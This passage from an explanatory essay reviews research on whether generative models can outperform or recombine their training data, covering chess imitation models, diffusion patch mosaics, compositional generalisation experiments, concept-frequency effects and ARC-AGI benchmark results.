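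They call the voting route skill denoising. When each of 100 experts was right about 20% of the facts and their errors were independent, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, it did about as well as one expert.

In skill selection, the model learns each subject mainly from people who know it. This can work even when most people share a misconception, if experts write about their own subjects more than other people do. Some of the simulated experts knew only 1% of the facts, but when there were enough of them and each wrote mostly about what they knew, the model's answers were almost perfect.

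Skill generalisation means answering a question that no single expert could. For example, one expert might know who wrote a film, and another might know which award that writer won. The model named the right award for 34% of such questions, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. When it wrote the writer's name before answering, its accuracy rose above 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that this reduces the problem to skill selection, because some expert could then answer each step.

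The result without the written step is lower than their theory might suggest. A model that prefers simple solutions should learn a general rule for combining facts once storing the facts and the rule takes less room than storing each combination separately. The training data had 80,000 two-step examples and only about 54,500 separate facts, yet the model failed on most new combinations.

A model imitating a weak player may also have more chess knowledge than its moves reflect. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, which takes a rating as input and predicts the move a player of that strength would make. They selected positions in which it blundered at low rating settings and found the best move at high ones. Its internal activity represented 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, about equally well at every setting. When the researchers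 retrained only the final layer to choose the best move, the model's accuracy at the lowest settings rose from 14.4% to 82.8%.

Maia-2 had learned from strong players as well as weak ones, so this isn't an example of a model playing better than the players it learned from. But it does show that a model can perform poorly even when it has useful knowledge, as GPT-3.5 seems to have done with its first drawings in Sharma and colleagues' experiment.

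### From chess moves to bicycles

The majority argument could also apply to drawings with different faults. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 drawings of bicycles, each with ten places where parts should join, and the artists get each joint right 40% of the time, independently. The chance of a drawing having all ten right is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000, so the corpus probably doesn't contain a single properly connected bicycle. But if the misses go in different directions, the most common way to draw each joint is still the right one. A model that drew every joint the most common way would produce a fully connected bicycle, probably better by that standard than any of its examples.

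The model couldn't do this by counting coordinates, because the drawings would differ in size and layout. It would have to learn that the fork ends at the hub, wherever the hub is. ChessFormer had a similar problem. Almost every position after about the fifteenth move is new, so the model has no recorded moves to count and has to estimate what the players in its training data would have done. Surpassing the examples in this way depends on generalisation.

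Drawing also offers more equally good choices than chess does. A wheel can look just as good at a height of 108, 110 or 112, so the good choices may split the vote while one common mistake gets the most votes. But once the wheel is placed, only a narrow range of numbers will connect the fork to it. Following the majority should therefore help more with joints, where models have had so much trouble, than with the curve of a beak.

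A model would still reproduce a fault that most of its examples share. If each of Willison's early pelicans is weird in its own way, a model trained on them might draw a better pelican than any of them. But it would probably still put both legs on the near side of the frame, as most of the original models did, and at a low temperature it might do so even more consistently than they did.

Skill selection could also help a model draw a pelican on a bicycle. People who draw birds for a living probably publish more bird drawings than other people do, and cycling enthusiasts probably publish more drawings of bicycles. A model could then learn each subject from the people who draw it well, even if no artist in the corpus was good at both.

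All this is inferred from chess and invented facts, and Zhang and colleagues leave most other domains to future work. They found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, but this doesn't show that the models surpassed the people who wrote their training data. Drawing also has no objective result, unlike a chess game.

Connected joints can be counted, so they offer a way to test whether the majority argument holds for drawing. A researcher could train one model on bicycles whose joints are misaligned in random directions and another on bicycles whose joints are all misaligned in the same direction, then have both draw at several temperatures. If the argument holds, the first model should connect more joints than its examples do at low temperatures, and the second should reproduce the misalignment.

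## Held-out combinations in controlled experiments

Castillo couldn't control the training data of the models he asked to draw animals on vehicles. A researcher who controls a training set can leave some combinations out, train a model on the rest and then ask it for the missing ones.

Suppose a model learns to draw ten shapes in ten colours, which makes 100 pairs. A researcher trains it on 80 pairs and holds out 20, making sure every shape and colour still appears in training. The model may have trained on green squares and red stars, but never on a green star.

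If the model can only copy, it has to answer a request for a green star with a picture from its training set. The closest picture has the right shape or the right colour, but not both. If the model can compose, it combines the star shape with the colour green.

| Model | Training pairs right | Held-out pairs right | Single properties right in held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 100% | 0% | 50% |
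| Composer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random guesser | 1% | 1% | 10% |

You can't distinguish a copier from a composer by their scores on the training pairs. Scores for single properties can also mislead, because the copier scores five times as high as the guesser without combining anything.

The researcher could also train on just 20 pairs, with each shape in two colours. Ten pairs, with each shape in only one colour, would be too few even for a model that combined shapes and colours perfectly. If every star were red and no other shape was, the model could not learn which word meant the colour.

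This test would be easy in SVG, because colour has its own attribute. A model could write the coordinates of a star and add `fill="green"`. The main experiments of this kind use pixels, letters or plain numbers instead of SVG.

### Why a perfect learner would only copy

Kamb and Ganguli (2024) studied image-producing diffusion models in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*. A diffusion model produces an image by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps. During training, it is given pictures with noise added and learns how to change each pixel to move back towards the original.

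A model that learned this perfectly could never make a new picture. At each step, it would estimate how likely each training picture was to be the original, and move towards all of them in proportion. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the weight of each training picture is proportional to

exp(−*d*²/2σ²),

where *d* is its distance from the noisy picture and σ² is the amount of noise left. Suppose there are two training pictures, with squared distances of 3 and 5. When σ² is 1, the nearer one gets 73% of the weight. When σ² is 0.1, it gets more than 99.99%. Moving towards the nearer picture also reduces its distance, which increases its weight further. The process ends with an exact copy of one training picture.

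Real diffusion models often produce pictures far from anything in their training data, so they must learn the task imperfectly. Kamb and Ganguli attribute this to two limits of convolutional networks, which process images through small windows. First, the change to each pixel depends only on nearby pixels. Second, the network applies the same rule everywhere, so it has little information about where a window is in the picture, except near the edges.

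The network therefore matches each window separately, so different parts of the new picture may move towards patches from different training pictures. In the resulting mosaic, each pixel takes its colour from the centre of the training patch that best fits its surroundings.

Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white. A perfect learner could produce only those two. A model with windows of three by three pixels could produce any black-and-white picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of its window. Any sequence of black and white vertical bands, each two pixels wide, satisfies this rule, so a picture 32 pixels wide could have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 patterns of bands. Only two of these pictures would be in the training data, although every patch would come from a training picture.

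### How well the patch theory predicts real pictures

Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory by giving it the same starting noise as trained networks and comparing the resulting pictures. The theory calculates its pictures directly from the training set, without training, although the researchers adjusted the window size to match the networks. They measured agreement with *r*², which is 1 for a perfect match. The median *r*² was between 0.89 and 0.96 for handwritten digits, clothes, faces and small photographs of objects and animals.

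The theory also reproduces the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs and tops with three arms. In the last stages, the windows are less than about five pixels across, too small to include all the legs, so different parts of the picture can each turn into a leg.

These mistakes look like the visible seams that the copying view predicts for drawings. But the same mechanism also produces an enormous number of new pictures by arranging patches from training pictures in new ways, so both views are partly right about these models.

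The theory fits less well when a network also has attention, a mechanism that relates distant parts of the picture. For 100 pictures by one such network, the theory's predictions had a median *r*² of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a theory of pure memorisation. Where the theory predicted a mosaic, the network often produced a more coherent object and a smoother background. Kamb and Ganguli leave a full account of attention to future work.

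Today's language models rely heavily on attention, and an SVG file has no pixels to divide into patches, so the theory makes no direct prediction about a pelican in SVG. The eye feature that Tarng and colleagues found also depended on an earlier circle, which could easily have fallen outside a small window.

### Variety matters more than volume

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, used grids like the one with shapes and colours. Their models received a picture and chose two labels for it, such as colour and shape. The models did not produce text or images.

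In a basic test, each property had three possible values, and the models trained on two of the three combinations for each value. They were almost perfect on these combinations. On unseen pairs of colours and handwritten digits, accuracy at naming the digit fell by around 78%, to less than the 33% expected from guessing. A likely reason is that each colour never appeared with one of the digits in training, so the models learned to treat the colour as evidence against that digit, which was the correct answer in the test.

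The researchers also used four times as many pictures of the same pairs, but accuracy on unseen pairs was still 60–80% lower than on familiar ones. Each value appeared in only one combination, as in the example where every star is red, so more red stars couldn't have helped the model separate colour from shape.

Training on more combinations did help:

| Share of all pairs in training | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
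|---|---|
| Under 10% | About the same as guessing |
| 25–75% | 60–80% |
| Over 75% | Over 90% on most of the datasets |

These scores are generous, since Uselis and colleagues deliberately picked the best version of each model by its results on the test itself.

Models that did well on unseen pairs tended to represent the two properties as separate parts that add up. If the activity for a red square is a "red" part plus a "square" part, the activity for an unseen red circle follows from three familiar pictures:

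red circle = red square + blue circle − blue square.

Uselis and colleagues prove that a model with this structure needs only two combinations for each value to handle all the others, or 20 pairs in the ten-by-ten grid. But the networks trained from scratch became strongly additive only after training on more than 75% of the pairs. Larger pretrained models, including CLIP, had some of this structure and did better, though none was perfect.

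Colour and shape are also unusually easy to separate, so we can't assume these results apply to drawing a pelican on a bicycle, where the feet have to reach the pedals.

### Larger grids can need a smaller share

If drawing models needed 75% of all combinations, a corpus with 1,000 animals and 100 vehicles would have to contain drawings of 75,000 different animal-vehicle pairs, each showing the animal on the vehicle. That requirement would come close to the same-subject claim. Two other studies suggest that the necessary share may fall as the number of parts grows.

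In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), a robot learned to carry out commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun. In each version of the experiment, it trained on a third of the possible commands. The largest vocabulary had six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns, which made 180 possible commands, and the robot succeeded on 85.1% of those it had not seen in training. With the smallest vocabulary, which made 48 possible commands, it succeeded on only 29% of the unseen ones.

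The share was the same, so the larger vocabulary seems to have helped. But it also meant training on 60 different commands instead of 16, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of more words from that of more examples.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, tested much larger sets of combinations, using simple networks that output numbers. Each task combined a few small mathematical functions, called modules. The network received a description of which modules to combine and some input numbers, and had to calculate the result. There are 560 ways to choose three modules from 16, and varying how strongly each one counts adds more combinations.

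The number of training tasks needed for good results on unseen combinations grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. In some experiments, the researchers held out as many as 99.9% of the tasks. Larger networks also did better when there was enough varied training data.

Redhardt and colleagues prove that a network can approximate the general rule with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, whereas memorising every combination takes exponentially growing capacity. A larger network therefore need not simply memorise more. The proof shows that such a network exists, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

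Every module also had to appear in the training tasks, and no group of modules could be combined only with its own members. Suppose all the red and orange shapes in a grid are round, and all the blue and green ones have corners. Even a training set that covers both groups thoroughly contains nothing that connects them, so the model may still fail on a red square.

The paper's first version, from July 2025, was titled *Scale leads to compositional generalization*. The October revision changed "leads" to "can lead", which fits these conditions better.

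Redhardt and colleagues also tested four image generators on prompts such as a panda in a Hawaiian shirt with melons for eyes. The generators tended to succeed on the kinds of prompt for which a simple probe could identify the requested items from the generator's internal activity. This fits the results with simple networks, but the generators' training data is unknown, so the combinations may not have been new.

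### When a model fails on the fourth pair

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, reached a much gloomier conclusion about models that produce text. The models had to transform strings of letters by applying two operations in turn, writing down the intermediate string before the answer:

- F1 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so `APPLE` becomes `NCCYR`.
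- F2 moves the first letter to the end, so `APPLE` becomes `PPLEA`.

The four possible sequences are F1 then F1, F1 then F2, F2 then F1, and F2 then F2. Models trained on the first three scored 100% on those three and 0.01% on F2 then F2.

The models always got the intermediate string right but almost always got the answer wrong. In training, F1 had always followed F2, and the models apparently kept applying F1 when they should have applied F2 again. Even the 0.01% score was probably accidental. Zhao and colleagues point out that for a string such as `ANAN`, applying F2 and then F1 gives the same answer as applying F2 twice. A model that always applied F1 second would therefore be right on 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or 0.006%, which rounds to 0.01%.

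Small model size alone doesn't explain the failure. The smallest GPT-style model had four layers and 68,000 parameters, whereas talkie has 13 billion, but Zhao and colleagues also trained models with up to 3 billion parameters and found the same pattern. They then fine-tuned two much larger pretrained models. On the held-out sequence, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 8.52%, and Qwen3 with 14 billion scored 0.01%.

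A better objection is that the training data lacked variety. Two operations give only four ordered pairs, and the rule "after F2 comes F1" fits every training example. Zhao and colleagues also tried a third operation, but each model in that test still trained on only two operations at a time, and fewer than 10% of its complete answers were right. The larger models could have learned the same wrong rule from fine-tuning on the same narrow pattern, whatever they had learned before.

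Very few examples of the missing sequence were enough to correct the mistake. The researchers report rapid improvement when these made up about 0.015% of the data, which is only about 70 examples if the percentage refers to all four-letter strings. Zhao and colleagues call this kind of fine-tuning a patch rather than true generalisation, but the models couldn't have memorised answers for hundreds of thousands of other strings from so few examples. The models had already learned both operations and seem to have needed evidence that F2 could follow itself. Similarly, in the experiments with rewards, a few two-part examples sometimes helped models combine skills.

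Zhao and colleagues' result is a good counterexample to the idea that a model that knows the parts can always combine them. It is weaker evidence about models that have learned thousands of parts and seen many examples of combining them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their letter puzzles may not capture the variety of natural language.

### Common and rare concepts

In a balanced grid, every part appears about equally often in training, but real collections contain far more cats than pelicans. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) counted how often concepts occurred in collections of captioned images and compared the counts with models' performance. The largest collection had about 400 million images. Some of the models classified images or matched them with captions, and others generated images from text.

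The title refers to the main finding, that steady improvement on a concept requires exponentially more examples of it. With invented numbers, a model that gets 40% right after 1,000 pictures of a bird and 50% after 10,000 would need 100,000 to reach 60%. "Zero-shot" tasks are ones a model hasn't been specifically trained to do. The paper argues that success on them still depends on how often the concepts appeared in pretraining.

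This is a correlation, and common things may also be easier to recognise or draw, but later work has strengthened the case that frequency matters. Uselis and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wiedemer and others as further evidence of the link. Redhardt and colleagues tested it directly by changing how often modules appeared. Making a few modules rare noticeably lowered performance on unseen combinations, but making a few especially common did not lower it. So the problem was having too few examples of some modules, not the imbalance itself.

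Combinations are much rarer than their parts. Uselis and colleagues found that even a collection of 400 million captioned images contained few or no examples of many plausible pairs, such as a tiny seat or a melted apple.

For drawing, these results suggest a more gradual version of the *parts claim*. A model may need only a few SVGs of pelicans to draw a poor pelican on a bicycle, but many more to draw a good one. In Castillo's test, models from all seven labs drew better cats than pelicans, as we'd expect if frequency matters, although a pelican may simply be harder to draw.

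### Puzzles designed to be new

The ARC Prize Foundation designs puzzles that are easy for people but should be new to AI models. An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after an unstated change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to another grid. A language model gives its answer as text. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3.0% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025 to 92.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026.

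The models' training data is secret, so these results are less informative about copying than the controlled experiments. A developer could generate thousands of similar puzzles and reward a model for solving them without ever training it on one from the test.

ARC-AGI-3 instead has the model play short games without instructions, so it must discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes two setups, or harnesses. In the standard one, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The other also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse its work.

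According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the games with the standard harness. People can solve all of them. If Sol's 92.5% on the earlier puzzles had come entirely from a general ability to work out new rules, we might expect it to score higher on the games. Practice on grid puzzles could explain the difference, but so could the new demands of exploring a game and remembering what happened.

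Memory was certainly part of the problem. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that scores tripled when the model could retain its reasoning and compress long conversations. The model was the same, so the improvement can't have come from practice, but three times 7.8% is still only about 23%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the next model's results at several levels of reasoning:

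| Reasoning level | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The fair comparison between the two models is 7.8% against 62.7%, both with the standard harness. Practice on similar games, better reasoning, or better note-taking could each account for some of that increase, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each contributed.

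Memorising the published games is unlikely to explain the scores, because they come from games that ARC Prize doesn't publish. In its account of an earlier competition, ARC Prize also mentions an entrant who found that results on the public games were a poor guide to the leaderboard. That is one person's experience with a different model, but it suggests that success on the public games doesn't automatically carry over.

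Astra also worked in ways that suited the particular games. It invented a compact notation to track objects and plans. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and moving patrols as it discovered the rules for them. This looks like composition, although a model that had practised on similar games might have learned to build such tools.

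Practice could also help explain Astra's speed. With the harness that preserves reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize tested roughly 500 members of the public and didn't select them for experience with puzzles. Someone who had already played thousands of similar games would probably need fewer actions too.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize praising the model's ability to "solve novel environments". The games in the test were probably new to Astra, but it may have seen games of the same type before. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

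Even extensive practice on puzzle games wouldn't make the solutions copies. It would be like training on many more of the 100 pairs of shapes and colours while still holding out the test pairs. OpenAI could measure how much practice contributed by training two otherwise identical models, one with puzzle games and one without, and comparing them on the same unpublished games.
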